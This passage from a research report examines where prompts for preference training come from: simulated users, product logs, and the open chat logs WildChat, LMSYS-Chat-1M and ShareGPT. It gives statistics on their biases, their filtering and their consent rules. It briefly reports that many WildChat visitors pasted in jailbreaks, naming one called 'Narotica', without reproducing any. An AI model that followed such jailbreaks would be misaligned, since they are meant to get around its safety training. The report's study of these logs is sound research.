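| Variety of words across opening messages | 94.0 | 94.6 | 74.4 |
| AI detector's confidence that a person wrote the message | 90.2% | 80.2% | 3.3% |
| Word overlap with the summary of the user's goal | 1.7% | 2.7% | 7.7% |
| Ending the conversation when the real user did (F1, maximum 100) | n/a | 63.5 | 1.4 |

The choice of simulator also changed how capable an assistant appeared. As the assistant, GPT-4o averaged 74.6 percent on 65 mathematics and programming tasks when GPT-4o also played the user, and 57.4 percent when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues regard the lower figure as more realistic. Part of the drop may instead have occurred because UserLM-8b revealed less of the information needed for the tasks and often added demands that were not in the original.

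*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) also found differences between human and simulated customers in customer service. Of the human customers' messages, 29.0 percent were short, compared with 1.0 percent of GPT-4o's. AI agents completed 63.6 percent of tasks with human customers and up to 77.8 percent with simulated ones, which volunteered information and stayed patient when the agent made mistakes.

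Simulated user messages can be convincing when judged one at a time. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) paired 998 real WildChat messages with a model's reconstructions of them. A model acting as judge rated the real message as more like a user's in 63.2 percent of pairs, so the reconstruction tied or won in more than a third. But a simulator that always produces the same believable user would pass such a test and still misrepresent a population of users. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) makes this objection and instead compares whole distributions of behavior, using 1,000 real conversations from 16 fields.

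Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, did this for 24 simulators. They took 5,000 WildChat conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, and had each simulator pursue the same goals. A model described how the user behaved in each conversation, and the researchers sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters of similar behavior. If $P(c)$ is the share of real conversations in cluster $c$ and $Q(c)$ the share of simulated ones, the gap between them is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

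$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{M(c)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_c Q(c)\log\frac{Q(c)}{M(c)}, \qquad M = \frac{P+Q}{2}$$

The difference is zero when the shares are identical. Two sets of real users with similar goals differed by 0.028 in coding and 0.020 in writing, which serves as the human baseline. The simulator closest to real users in coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro, differed from them by 0.246, about nine times the baseline. In writing, the closest was UserLM-8b at 0.411, about twenty times the baseline, even though its training data overlapped with the test. The simulators were fairly close to real users in the kinds of requests they made and the background they gave, but further off in style and in how they responded from turn to turn.

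These differences affect the assistants that train with simulated users. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant with reinforcement learning, changing only the simulator. They asked 283 people to work on writing tasks with two assistants side by side and choose between their answers. The copy that trained with a role-playing model won 50.6 percent of comparisons with the original assistant, which is not a detectable improvement. The copy that trained with a simulator built from WildChat messages won 58.1 percent.

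Making the role-playing more realistic helped somewhat. On WildBench, a test built from held-out WildChat conversations, the copy trained with plain role-playing beat the original in 55.4 percent of cases. The figure rose to 59.9 percent with real opening messages and 61.3 percent with personas. It was 68.4 percent with the WildChat-trained simulator, which had an advantage on this test because its training data came from the same source. The simulator's lead over plain role-playing was largest in creative writing and was not significant in mathematics or coding.

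Suh and colleagues also found that testing the assistant with a different simulator can reveal an unrealistic one before launch. They had trained one copy of the assistant with the plain role-playing simulator and another with the WildChat-trained simulator. When tested with the role-playing simulator, the copies scored 88.5 and 88.7 out of 100, respectively. When tested with the WildChat-trained simulator, they scored 72.9 and 82.5.

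These studies don't test the hardest part for a developer before a product has users, which is whether a model can predict what those users will want. UserLM-8b and the simulator that worked best for Suh and colleagues both needed another product's logs to train on. In the WildChat experiments, even the role-playing models received goals that researchers had extracted from real conversations. The results therefore show only how well a model can express a request that somebody once made. The developer can check a model's predictions about a new product's users only against requests from testers or, after launch, from the users themselves.

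## How do a product's logs become preference prompts?

Once a product has users, they write prompts without being commissioned. But most log entries contain only one answer and no judgment, so the developer has to add the rest of the comparison. It needs permission to use the messages. It then takes a sample, filters out the messages it can't use, has current models write new answers, and asks annotators to compare them.

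Messages drop out along the way, and not evenly. Let $d_k$ be the share of real traffic that belongs to kind $k$, and $s_k$ the fraction of those prompts that survive permission, sampling and filtering. The share of kind $k$ in the training data is then

$$p_k = \frac{d_k\, s_k}{\sum_j d_j\, s_j}$$

Logged prompts match the deployment distribution only if $s_k$ is about the same for every kind of prompt, but most rules that developers apply remove some kinds more often than others.

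### OpenAI's rules for InstructGPT

OpenAI took InstructGPT's customer prompts only from the Playground, its test page, and not from customers using the API in production, because informed consent was easier to get in the Playground, according to Ouyang and colleagues. Whenever users switched to an InstructGPT model there, OpenAI showed them an alert that it could use their prompts to train future versions. It had also posted a message about this in its Slack channel for developers when the beta began.

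Production traffic has no such place for a notice. If a travel agency builds a booking assistant on the API, its software sends the prompts, and the travelers who typed them may not know that OpenAI is involved. OpenAI can't show them a pop-up, and the agency can't easily agree on their behalf.

Customers use the Playground to try things out, so the restriction meant that prompts might not resemble what their finished products send. Ouyang and colleagues stopped asking annotators to rate whether answers were potentially harmful because the rating required too much speculation about how people would use the answers, especially when the prompts came from the Playground and not from real products.

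The researchers then looked for prompts that began with the same long stretch of text and removed the duplicates. A customer who is testing a template may send it many times with one detail changed. A pet shop, for example, might request the same product description for forty kinds of dog food. Without this step, such repeated templates would have been overrepresented in the reward model's training data.

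They also limited each organization to roughly 200 prompts. Their main text gives the limit per user ID and their appendix gives it per organization, which could differ for a company with several accounts. With about 27,000 customer prompts in the reward model's training set, no organization could supply more than about 0.8 percent. The average customer supplied about five, so the limit probably affected only the heaviest users. It keeps one heavy user from outweighing hundreds of occasional ones, but it also makes the data less representative of actual traffic. If one customer sends a third of all prompts, a capped dataset underrepresents that third.

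The researchers also split the data by organization. If the pet shop's prompts appeared in both the training and the test data, a reward model could do well on the test by learning what annotators liked in that shop's descriptions. Because each organization's prompts appear in only one of the sets, the test results show how the models handle unfamiliar customers, though all of those customers came through the same waitlist.

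The researchers removed personal information from the training prompts, then had newer models answer them. Most of the answers that annotators ranked came from models trained with supervised fine-tuning, and some came from models also trained with reinforcement learning.

Any developer that uses logged prompts has to obtain new answers to them. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, fine-tuned a reward model on 150,000 prompts with three ranked answers each. Most of the prompts came from existing preference datasets, which already had two answers per prompt, so the researchers added only one. A small number came from real users of online chat platforms, and the researchers had to generate all three answers for those. Company staff with relevant expertise then ranked the answers.

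### How NVIDIA chose prompts for HelpSteer3-Preference

NVIDIA's researchers built HelpSteer3-Preference from two open chat logs, WildChat and ShareGPT. ShareGPT contains conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share. An earlier NVIDIA dataset had already used it for general English prompts, so the researchers took general English prompts from WildChat and used ShareGPT for coding and non-English prompts.

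In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) removed WildChat prompts that called for code or a language other than English. They also removed prompts shorter than ten characters, which were mostly greetings, and prompts that asked about the chatbot's identity or contained keywords related to OpenAI or ChatGPT. Keyword rules are easy to apply, but this one also removes a student's request for help with an essay about ChatGPT. The researchers used another filter to remove unsafe prompts, and annotators skipped any that it missed.

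One selected prompt reads, in full, "Tourism marriage". The model interpreted this as destination weddings. An annotator found the answer mostly helpful and noted that the prompt gave no clear context.

The researchers then used stratified sampling, which means dividing the prompts into groups and drawing a chosen number from each. They sorted the WildChat prompts by topic and drew equally from every topic, regardless of how often users had raised it. A language model also rated each prompt's complexity from 1 to 5, and the researchers drew extra prompts from the top two levels. They grouped the ShareGPT prompts by programming language or human language and set each group's share based mainly on how common that language was in the log.

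| Subset | Source | Grouped by | Comparisons | Average prompt length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | WildChat | Topic and complexity | 18,638 | 2,545 |
| Science, technology, engineering and mathematics | WildChat | Topic and complexity | 4,918 | 2,588 |
| Code | ShareGPT | Programming language | 8,857 | 3,343 |
| Multilingual | ShareGPT | Human language | 8,063 | 2,110 |
| **Total** | | | **40,476** | **2,638** |

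Code makes up 22 percent of the comparisons, but that figure doesn't measure how often people ask chatbots for code. The dataset keeps users' wording but not the proportions in which they ask for things, so it can contain real user prompts without reflecting the real mix of prompts. Changing the proportions can be a sensible tradeoff, since it gives rare topics more weight in training.

Logged prompts also become outdated. ShareGPT's conversations end in April 2023, while the answers in HelpSteer3-Preference came from models popular in August 2024. Wang and colleagues suggest that the multilingual prompts may be easier because early ChatGPT users knew the models were weak in languages other than English and kept their requests simple.

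### Conversations that contain another model's answers

Many logged conversations continue after the first answer. Suppose a user asks how to help a cat and a new dog live together. The chatbot recommends a baby gate, and the user replies, "What if he jumps over it?" That question makes sense only after an answer that mentions something to jump over.

A developer that owns the log can simply keep the original answers. NVIDIA wanted a dataset that companies could use commercially, and the answers in both logs came from OpenAI's models. As Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *HelpSteer2*, several providers forbid customers to use their models' output to develop competing models. Keeping only the opening messages would have avoided the problem but lost every follow-up. NVIDIA kept the users' messages and replaced the answers between them:

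$$x = (m_1,\; b_1,\; m_2,\; \ldots,\; b_{T-1},\; m_T)$$

Here $T$ is the number of user messages, $m_t$ is the user's message at turn $t$ and $b_t$ is the new answer to it. The user's next message, $m_{t+1}$, may not make sense as a reply to $b_t$.

For HelpSteer2, an English-only dataset of 10,681 prompts, the researchers trained a model to write assistant answers that fit the user's messages. It received all of the user's messages in advance, with the assistant's answers hidden, and filled in the answers one at a time. In one training example, a user asks what to expect at a ski resort, then asks about activities there, and then writes "No, I'm a beginner". The hidden answer before that message has to include a question the user could answer with "no", such as whether they know anything about skiing.

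Training on such examples did not work well enough. The researchers added reinforcement learning with a reward model that favored answers consistent with the rest of the conversation. Even then, they generated 16 candidates for every missing answer and ranked them in three ways. One ranking used that reward model and another used a reward model for general helpfulness and safety. The remaining one used a model $q$ that had learned to write user messages, and it scored each candidate $b$ by how likely it made the user's actual next message:

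$$\log q(m_{t+1} \mid m_1,\; b_1,\; \ldots,\; m_t,\; b)$$

The candidate with the best average rank went into the conversation. In one case, a user wants to calm the nerves of an acquaintance who is about to resign. The new answer suggests trying humor, and in the real next message, the user asks for a joke about people resigning. The answer fits that request partly because the model had access to it when writing. A deployed assistant never has access to the user's next message, so conversations repaired this way may run more smoothly than real ones.

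For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues had the models that wrote the final answers also write the earlier answers in each logged conversation. These were ordinary assistants, not specially trained to fill in missing answers. Annotators saw the new conversation instead of the original and compared only the two answers to its last message. A logged conversation with four user messages therefore yields one comparison, instead of the four an annotator would produce by writing four messages live.

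The annotators rated each pair from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. The researchers kept the three ratings that agreed most. They dropped the pair if any annotator had called both answers invalid, or if the three ratings still differed by more than two points. They took large disagreements as a sign that the task was too subjective or that annotators had missed something important. The disagreement filter probably removes more requests for poems than requests for facts, since people disagree more about poems.

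### What regeneration can break

A broken reference is the easiest damage to spot. If the new answer recommends keeping the cat and the dog in separate rooms, the "it" in the user's follow-up, "What if he jumps over it?", no longer refers to anything.

Corrections cause more trouble. Suppose the logged model gave the wrong year for an event and the user replied, "No, it was 1987." If the new answer says 1987, the user is now correcting a mistake that isn't there. One of the two final answers might politely point this out, while the other apologizes. If annotators tend to prefer the apology, the reward model learns to favor apologies for errors the assistant never made.

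Some damage can't be detected by reading the conversation. People often write a follow-up because an answer was vague, too long or wrong, and a better answer might have ended the conversation or led it elsewhere. The follow-ups in ShareGPT are reactions to ChatGPT as it was in early 2023 or before. If a stronger model's answers replace ChatGPT's, the conversation can be coherent and still end in a request that users of the stronger model would seldom make.

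Wang and colleagues read some of the HelpSteer2 conversations and found most of them coherent, though some contained contradictions or unhelpful answers. They don't consider this a major problem because annotators can still judge the last answer in the context of what came before it. Under their guidelines, if a conversation opens with nonsense, the annotator should judge how well the final answer deals with it.

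That defense is fair for each individual comparison, since one answer to a strange conversation can still be better than another. But the conversations may not resemble those a deployed assistant has to continue, in which the user really is replying to the assistant. Wang and colleagues don't report how many conversations were damaged, but they can make up at most about 29 percent of HelpSteer2's prompts, because only that share is multi-turn.

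A developer with its own logs can avoid most of these problems by keeping the logged answers and generating new ones only for the user's last message. The prompt then contains an older model's style and mistakes, but the user's follow-up messages still fit the answers before them.

### What permission leaves out

Developers can use logs from their own products only as their terms allow, and those terms treat personal and business accounts differently. Under OpenAI's policies as of 2025, the company could train on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opted out, but it excluded temporary chats. It could train on conversations from ChatGPT's business, enterprise and education plans only if the customer opted in. OpenAI adopted the same rule for API data in March 2023.

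Before it announced new consumer terms in August 2025, Anthropic generally did not train on consumer chats unless users opted in or sent feedback. The new terms asked people on its Free, Pro and Max plans to choose whether to allow training. The choice applies to new and resumed chats and coding sessions. If users agree, Anthropic keeps the data for up to five years instead of 30 days. They can change their choice later, but this doesn't affect models already trained on their chats. The new terms don't apply to Anthropic's business, government and education plans or its API.

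Users paste in emails from colleagues, messages from relatives and documents that belong to an employer, and they can't give consent on behalf of those other parties. Filters for personal information catch some of this material, but they look for names and phone numbers, and a family quarrel can be recognizable even if it contains neither.

These account rules also affect which kinds of work appear in the usable logs. A law firm that reviews contracts, an insurer that extracts figures from claims and a retailer whose support bot answers from a manual are likely to use a business plan or the API, so their prompts are excluded unless they opt in. Some office work still gets in, because many people do it on personal accounts. At Anthropic, the exclusion probably affects coding less than other business tasks, since the consumer terms cover coding sessions.

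Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA expected a similar gap in ShareGPT because it contains only what ChatGPT users were willing to share. They thought it would have few requests to summarize documents, extract information or answer questions from a supplied text, all of which businesses need. So they added some proprietary prompts of these kinds, which made up less than 5 percent of HelpSteer2. The original HelpSteer dataset consisted entirely of such business tasks, and its prompts averaged 2,492 characters, compared with 713 in HelpSteer2. Much of what is missing from consumer logs may therefore be long prompts that contain a document.

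Individual opt-outs have the same effect if the people who opt out ask for different things than the people who don't. Someone who writes about an illness or a divorce has more reason to refuse than someone who wants a recipe. Outsiders would need opt-out rates by topic to measure this effect. The table shows how uneven permission could change a developer's data.

| Kind of prompt (invented figures) | Share of traffic ($d_k$) | Fraction usable ($s_k$) | Share of usable logs ($p_k$) |
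|---|---|---|---|
| Personal writing | 50% | 70% | 73% |
| Code | 30% | 40% | 25% |
| Company documents | 20% | 5% | 2% |

A developer that knows the real shares can correct for this by weighting the prompts. In the example, each usable prompt about a company document would count 14 times as much as one about personal writing. But a few willing customers would then represent all the others, and their documents may not be typical. If no customers of a certain kind have given permission, weighting can't help. The developer then has to persuade some of them to opt in, or pay annotators to write prompts that imitate their work.

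## Whose requests do the open chat logs record?

The best-known open chat logs are WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT. How each one came together affected whose requests it contains. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, compared all three:

| | WildChat (first version) | LMSYS-Chat-1M | ShareGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | April 2023 to April 2024 | April to August 2023 | Up to April 2023 |
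| Conversations | 1,039,785 | 1,000,000 | 94,145 |
| IP addresses | 204,736 | 210,479 | n/a |
| User messages per conversation | 2.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Average length of a user message (tokens) | 296 | 70 | 94 |
| Share in English | 53% | 78% | 92% |
| User messages that OpenAI's moderation filter flags | 6.05% | 3.08% | 0.16% |

### WildChat: free access in return for consent

Zhao and colleagues put two chatbots on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and demos. One ran on GPT-3.5 and the other on GPT-4. Visitors paid nothing and needed no account, but they had to accept a data agreement and then confirm in a second window that the researchers could publish their conversations.

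The researchers suspected that this offer attracted an unusual crowd. Hugging Face's visitors tend to work in or near IT, and people had shared the link on Reddit. Anonymity may also have attracted people who wanted to write things they would avoid on a site that requires registration. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that the users may also have included other groups, such as people with lower incomes and people in countries that ban ChatGPT. The locations fit the last suggestion, since about 30 percent of the traffic came from Russia, mainland China and Hong Kong, where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT, compared with 22 percent from the United States. The log contains 68 languages.

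Zhao and colleagues classified the opening prompts in a sample of 1,000 conversations and found that 61.9 percent asked for creative writing or help with writing, while 6.7 percent were about coding. They had expected many coding questions from users in IT.

The researchers also ran a second toxicity classifier, Detoxify. At least one of the two tools flagged 10.5 percent of user messages, and both flagged 3.7 percent. The researchers read messages that only one tool had flagged and found most of them toxic, so the higher figure is probably more accurate. Of the messages that OpenAI's filter flagged, 88.5 percent were sexual. Many visitors had pasted in jailbreaks, texts meant to get around a model's safety training. One of these, called "Narotica", appears 3,903 times but came from only 211 users.

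The researchers kept the service running, and a later version, WildChat-4.8M, extends to August 1, 2025. Its main release has 3,199,860 conversations. According to Suh and colleagues, this release leaves out 1.54 million toxic conversations, about a third of the total. (This share can't be compared directly with the 10.5 percent above, which counts messages.) A developer who downloads the main release therefore gets a much less toxic log than the service produced.

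### LMSYS-Chat-1M: people trying out models

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) draws its conversations from a free website that offered 25 models. Visitors could chat with one model, choose two to compare, or enter Chatbot Arena, where two anonymous models answer the same prompt and the visitor votes for the better answer. Visitors didn't need an account and consented to publication by accepting the site's terms of use. The researchers regularly published a leaderboard of models to keep people interested.

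The researchers describe most of the site's users as hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. These users had real reasons for writing, but someone who asks a riddle to test a model already knows the answer. Nearly half of the conversations (490,712) were with Vicuna-13B, a version of the site's default model, and only 7,304 were with GPT-4.

Zheng and colleagues sorted prompts from 100,000 English conversations into 20 clusters. Five were about coding and software, and three were about unsafe topics. Two others contained many prompts built from the same template, which scripts may have submitted in batches. The analysis left out prompts shorter than 32 characters or longer than 1,536, so it covers few greetings or pasted documents. Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) mapped a sample of both logs in *WildVis* and found clusters of chemistry conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M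 and more creative writing in WildChat.

OpenAI's filter flagged 54,427 of the million conversations, 33,968 of them for sexual content. Zheng and colleagues believe the filter missed others. The table shows a higher rate of flagged messages in WildChat, so such requests aren't limited to sites for comparing models.

*How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) examines the 777,453 English conversations in more detail. The filter flagged 4.0 percent of opening messages and 3.3 percent of later ones, which means that many people arrived with these requests in mind. The researchers also used a list of typical phrases to search for insults, threats and jailbreaks. Of the messages that either method caught, 37 percent were exact copies of an earlier one.

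The choice of models also affected what people wrote. Depending on the model, between 0.2 and 7.0 percent of opening messages contained harassment or hate. The data can't show whether some models attracted more hostile visitors or the same visitors wrote differently to different models. Zeng and colleagues warn against treating any of these rates as typical of deployed assistants.

### ShareGPT: conversations people chose to show

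ShareGPT's users chose which conversations to share after seeing the answers, whereas WildChat's users agreed to publication before typing anything. ShareGPT's users probably left out conversations that were private, embarrassing or dull, which would explain why OpenAI's filter flags so few of the messages. ShareGPT's conversations are also longer than those in the other logs, perhaps because people are more inclined to share a long exchange that went well.

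Newer collections also depend on which conversations users choose to share. *ShareChat* (2025) contains shared conversations from several services, including ChatGPT and Grok, and *sharetrawl* extended it in September 2026 to 244,484 conversations from nine platforms. Adding platforms brings in more kinds of users but still leaves out conversations that people prefer not to share.

### Copied prompts and automated traffic

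Many WildChat messages reuse existing text. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) searched WildChat-4.8M for templates, which they defined as 500-character openings shared by at least 100 conversations. Templates account for 39 percent of the dataset.

In 145,547 conversations, the user pasted in instructions for turning a short idea into a detailed prompt for Midjourney, an image generator. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, found that these instructions went viral in 2023 and had effectively disappeared from the log after September 2024. The template accounted for 16 percent of their sample of about 27,000 English conversations. People were apparently copying a popular trick, so the requests are real, but a reward model trained on them would get thousands of nearly identical prompts.

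An even larger group, 200,698 conversations, opens with the instruction that the model is an AI named Zexy in a chat group for the game Blockman Go. All of those in Potts and Sudhof's sample date from April to July 2025. Their best guess is that someone was using the free service to run an online bot. Other common templates are for labeling financial terms, checking whether a text is a job advertisement or writing about a film in Russian. One, with 44,020 conversations, is for generating synthetic training data, so even a log of real traffic can include requests from another developer's data pipeline.

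Excluding heavy users leaves much of this templated traffic in place. Hicke and Tomlinson excluded addresses with more than 161 conversations and addresses that appeared to be shared networks. That removed 677,000 conversations, but templated conversations make up 39 percent of the dataset, or about 1.25 million, so at least half a million of them must have come from addresses that passed the filter. OpenAI's limit of 200 prompts per customer for InstructGPT would not have affected those addresses. Its other rule, which removed prompts with a long shared beginning, would have worked much better.

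After dropping exact duplicates and everything already in the first WildChat release, Suh and colleagues had 1,016,665 English conversations. A filter for repeated wording then removed about three quarters of them, leaving 247,830.

The share of automated traffic varies between logs. compar:IA is a French service where people compare two models' answers. In its log of 410,016 conversations, *Worth the Wait?* (2026) traces 14,893, or 3.6 percent, to 119 automated accounts or devices. The methods differ too much for an exact comparison with WildChat, but a developer has to check each log separately.

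### What companies report about their own traffic

Companies can study their users' conversations without publishing them. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used automated classifiers to categorize a representative sample of conversations from ChatGPT's consumer plans, which had 700 million weekly users. Practical guidance, information seeking and writing made up nearly 80 percent of conversations. Writing accounted for 28 percent of messages and computer programming for 4 percent.

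ChatGPT's users had changed since its early days. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that, among users whose names could be classified, the share with typically feminine names rose from 37 percent in January 2024 to 52 percent by July 2025. Users aged 18 to 25 sent 46 percent of messages, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a news summary of the study. WildChat's users are anonymous, so nobody can make the same comparison for them.

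Claude's users ask for different things. Coding was the largest single use, at 35 percent, according to The Decoder's report on Anthropic's data from February 2026. The ten most common tasks made up 19 percent of use on Claude.ai, down from 24 percent three months earlier. Anthropic's March 2026 report describes coding as moving from the chat site to the API, so a log from the chat site alone would miss more and more of that work. Anthropic's June 2026 report separates chat and Cowork conversations from API traffic, which should make such shifts easier to follow.

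Business accounts are also used differently. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analyzed ChatGPT Enterprise use, including more than 17 million messages from over 1,500 organizations. Employees used it for writing, technical work, communication and combining information from different sources. OpenAI's consumer study excludes these accounts, so its representative sample covers only part of ChatGPT's use.

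### Comparing the categories

The figures for writing, 62 percent in WildChat and 28 percent in ChatGPT, are not directly comparable. WildChat's category is "assisting or creative writing", which may include requests that OpenAI would count as practical guidance. Zhao and colleagues also classified opening prompts, while OpenAI's figure covers all messages.

Even within one log, the estimated share of coding depends heavily on the method. Zhao and colleagues put coding at 6.7 percent of WildChat, while Hicke and Tomlinson put programming at 14.5 percent among its less active users. The two studies used different classifiers, samples and averaging methods. Similar differences could easily explain a twofold gap between two companies' reports. It is harder for them to explain the gap between Claude's 35 percent for coding and ChatGPT's 4 percent, which is more than eightfold.

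Hicke and Tomlinson offer a better comparison because they applied the same classifier to WildChat and Microsoft's Bing Copilot. They used Copilot conversations from April to September 2024 and only those WildChat conversations from before September 2024, a cutoff that avoids most of the automated traffic. Low activity means a person used the service on 1 to 10 days, and high activity means 26 days or more.

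| Subject of conversation | Copilot, low activity | Copilot, high activity | WildChat, low activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing and editing | 3.5% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Programming | 5.1% | 8.9% | 14.5% |
| Computers and electronics | 9.5% | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Home and car | 4.9% | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Food and drink | 2.6% | 1.3% | 0.9% |

Even people who rarely used WildChat asked for programming and creative writing more often, and about travel, food and the home less often, than Copilot's most active users did. Overall, WildChat's mix of subjects was closer to that of Copilot's high-activity users (a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.19) than to that of its low-activity users (0.28). Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that "power users" are overrepresented in WildChat.

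Copilot is not a neutral standard, though, because it belongs to a search engine. At the start of the study period, 62 percent of its conversations were simple factual lookups, compared with 32 percent in WildChat, so part of the gap reflects what people expect from Bing. The Copilot data also came only from the English-language interface.

"Power user" can also suggest more skill than WildChat's visitors had. Potts and Sudhof had a model rate how well users worked with the AI, for example whether they refined their requests and checked the answers, and few received the highest rating. WildChat's visitors seem to resemble Copilot's most active users in what they ask for, but most are not especially skilled at working with the AI.

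### Representative of which population?

A representative sample has the same mix as some population, so the developer first has to name the population. That includes deciding whether to count prompts or people. Suppose there are $U$ users, user $u$ sends $n_u$ prompts, and a fraction $q_u(k)$ of them are of kind $k$. The share of kind $k$ can then mean either of two things:

$$\text{share of traffic} = \frac{\sum_u n_u\, q_u(k)}{\sum_u n_u}, \qquad \text{average share per user} = \frac{1}{U}\sum_u q_u(k)$$

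If nine people each ask one cooking question and a programmer sends 91 coding prompts, coding makes up 91 percent of the traffic, but the average share across the ten users is 10 percent. A sample of the traffic matches the deployment distribution. A developer that wants to serve each user equally well might prefer the average across users. That average is hard to calculate from an open log because one person may use several IP addresses and several people may share an address.

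The requests in a log also depend on when it was collected. Over the months Hicke and Tomlinson studied, the share of WildChat conversations that asked the model to write or edit something rose from 23 to 55 percent. In ChatGPT, the share of messages unrelated to work grew from 53 percent to more than 70 percent. LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT both end in 2023, before most of that change.

The open logs record real requests, apart from the automated traffic, but none represents chatbot users in general. WildChat comes closest to representing people who want a free, anonymous chatbot, and a startup planning such a service could reasonably use it to predict its first requests. It would be a poor guide for a company building an assistant for its own staff. LMSYS-Chat-1M would suit a site where people test models, and ShareGPT mostly contains conversations that early ChatGPT users thought worth sharing.

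Reweighting an open chat log to match a company's published usage shares would correct the proportion of writing requests, but not the kinds of writing requested. About a tenth of all ChatGPT messages ask for edits or comments on text the user supplies, such as a draft email. If a developer weights WildChat's writing prompts to match writing's share of ChatGPT messages, many of them will still be requests for Midjourney prompts.

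## How do annotator-written and logged prompts differ?

Logged prompts contain more sexual, violent and otherwise sensitive material than annotator-written ones, and are unclear somewhat more often. Neither kind is consistently longer or more multilingual, because length and language depend heavily on whom the researchers recruited and what they asked for. Most of the evidence comes from comparing collections that also differ in date, setting and instructions, so the differences don't always come from the source of the prompts.

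### Length and task

InstructGPT allows a comparison within one project. Ouyang and colleagues measured the prompts in its fine-tuning data separately for annotators and customers:

| Prompt length (tokens) | Mean | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by annotators | 437 | 42 | 324 | 673 |
| Sent by customers | 153 | 19 | 67 | 186 |

The annotators' prompts are longer throughout, but few-shot templates inflate their figures. The wide spread in length suggests a mix of short, plain requests and long templates. The figures don't separate the two, so it's unclear from them whether OpenAI's annotators wrote longer plain requests than its customers did.

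In other collections, authored prompts are mostly shorter than logged ones. This table combines figures from Zhao and colleagues with a row on Anthropic's data from Zheng and colleagues:

| Collection | Who wrote the prompts | Number of writers | Average user message (tokens) | Languages | Messages OpenAI's filter flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | Paid annotators | 143 | 18.9 | 1 | n/a |
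| Open Assistant | Volunteers | 13,500 | 33.4 | 11 | 0.53% |
| Dolly | Experts | n/a | 110.3 | 1 | 0.00% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Visitors to a free site | 210,479 | 69.8 | 65 | 3.08% |
| WildChat | Visitors to a free site | 204,736 | 295.6 | 68 | 6.05% |

(The numbers of writers for the two logs are counts of IP addresses.)

Anthropic's annotators may have written so briefly because they were chatting with a model, one message at a time. WildChat's average message is more than 15 times as long, but a fairly small number of very long messages accounts for much of the difference. The standard deviation of WildChat's message lengths is 1,609 tokens, over five times the average.

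Prompt length also depends on the task. Among InstructGPT's prompts, the median was 18 tokens for open questions, 52 for requests to write something and 284 for summarization requests, which usually include the text to summarize. A developer can raise the average length of annotator-written prompts by commissioning more summarization requests, so a difference in average length between annotator-written and logged prompts may only reflect a different mix of tasks.

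### Language and topic

English accounts for 56 percent of the messages in Open Assistant, 53 percent in WildChat and 92 percent in ShareGPT. Open Assistant and WildChat differ more in their other languages. Spanish makes up 17.6 percent of Open Assistant and 2.7 percent of WildChat, while Chinese makes up 4.1 percent of Open Assistant and 13.4 percent of WildChat. These shares depend on who heard about a project or website and wanted to take part.

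To compare the range of prompts in different collections, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 on each collection's opening prompts and measured how well it predicted the others'. If a model trained on one collection predicts another's prompts well, the first probably contains similar prompts. The copy trained on WildChat predicted Open Assistant's prompts better than any other copy except the one trained on Open Assistant itself. It also predicted Dolly's prompts nearly as well as the best copy did. However, WildChat had an advantage because it is far larger than Open Assistant or Dolly.

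The researchers also sampled 10,000 opening prompts from each collection and drew maps that place similar prompts near each other. WildChat's prompts covered nearly all the areas the other collections did, and some others. A flat map shows similarity only roughly, but with equal samples, a collection can't cover more of the map just because it has more prompts. Both tests suggest that most authored prompts have counterparts in a large log, while some logged prompts have no counterpart in the authored collections.

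### Sensitive and unclear requests

OpenAI's annotators labeled many of InstructGPT's prompts for features such as sensitive content. Ouyang and colleagues report the results by dataset, not by source. But about 89 percent of the fine-tuning prompts came from annotators and about 80 percent of the reward model's prompts came from customers, which makes it possible to estimate a rate for each source. If $w$ is the authored fraction of a dataset, the share $s$ of its prompts that have a given label is

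$$s = w\,a + (1 - w)\,c$$

where $a$ is the share of authored prompts with that label and $c$ is the share of customer prompts with it. If $a$ and $c$ are the same in both datasets, the two datasets give two equations that determine them.

| Label | Fine-tuning set | Reward model set | Estimate for authored prompts | Estimate for customer prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content | 0.9% | 6.9% | about 0% | 8.6% |
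| Asks for a moral judgment | 0.3% | 1.1% | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| Ambiguous | 5.1% | 7.9% | 4.6% | 8.7% |
| Answer should use only the information supplied | 27.4% | 19.4% | 28.7% | 17.1% |
| Asks for opinionated content | 8.6% | 7.7% | 8.7% | 7.4% |
| Sets explicit constraints (other than on safety) | 25.6% | 26.3% | 25.5% | 26.5% |

The estimates are rough. For sensitive content, the calculated rate for authored prompts is slightly below zero, which is impossible, so the rates can't have been exactly the same in both datasets. OpenAI also changed the labels during the project, and not every prompt received all of them. But the same calculation on the smaller validation sets gives 0.6 percent for authored prompts and 6.4 percent for customer prompts, so nearly all of the sensitive prompts seem to have come from customers.

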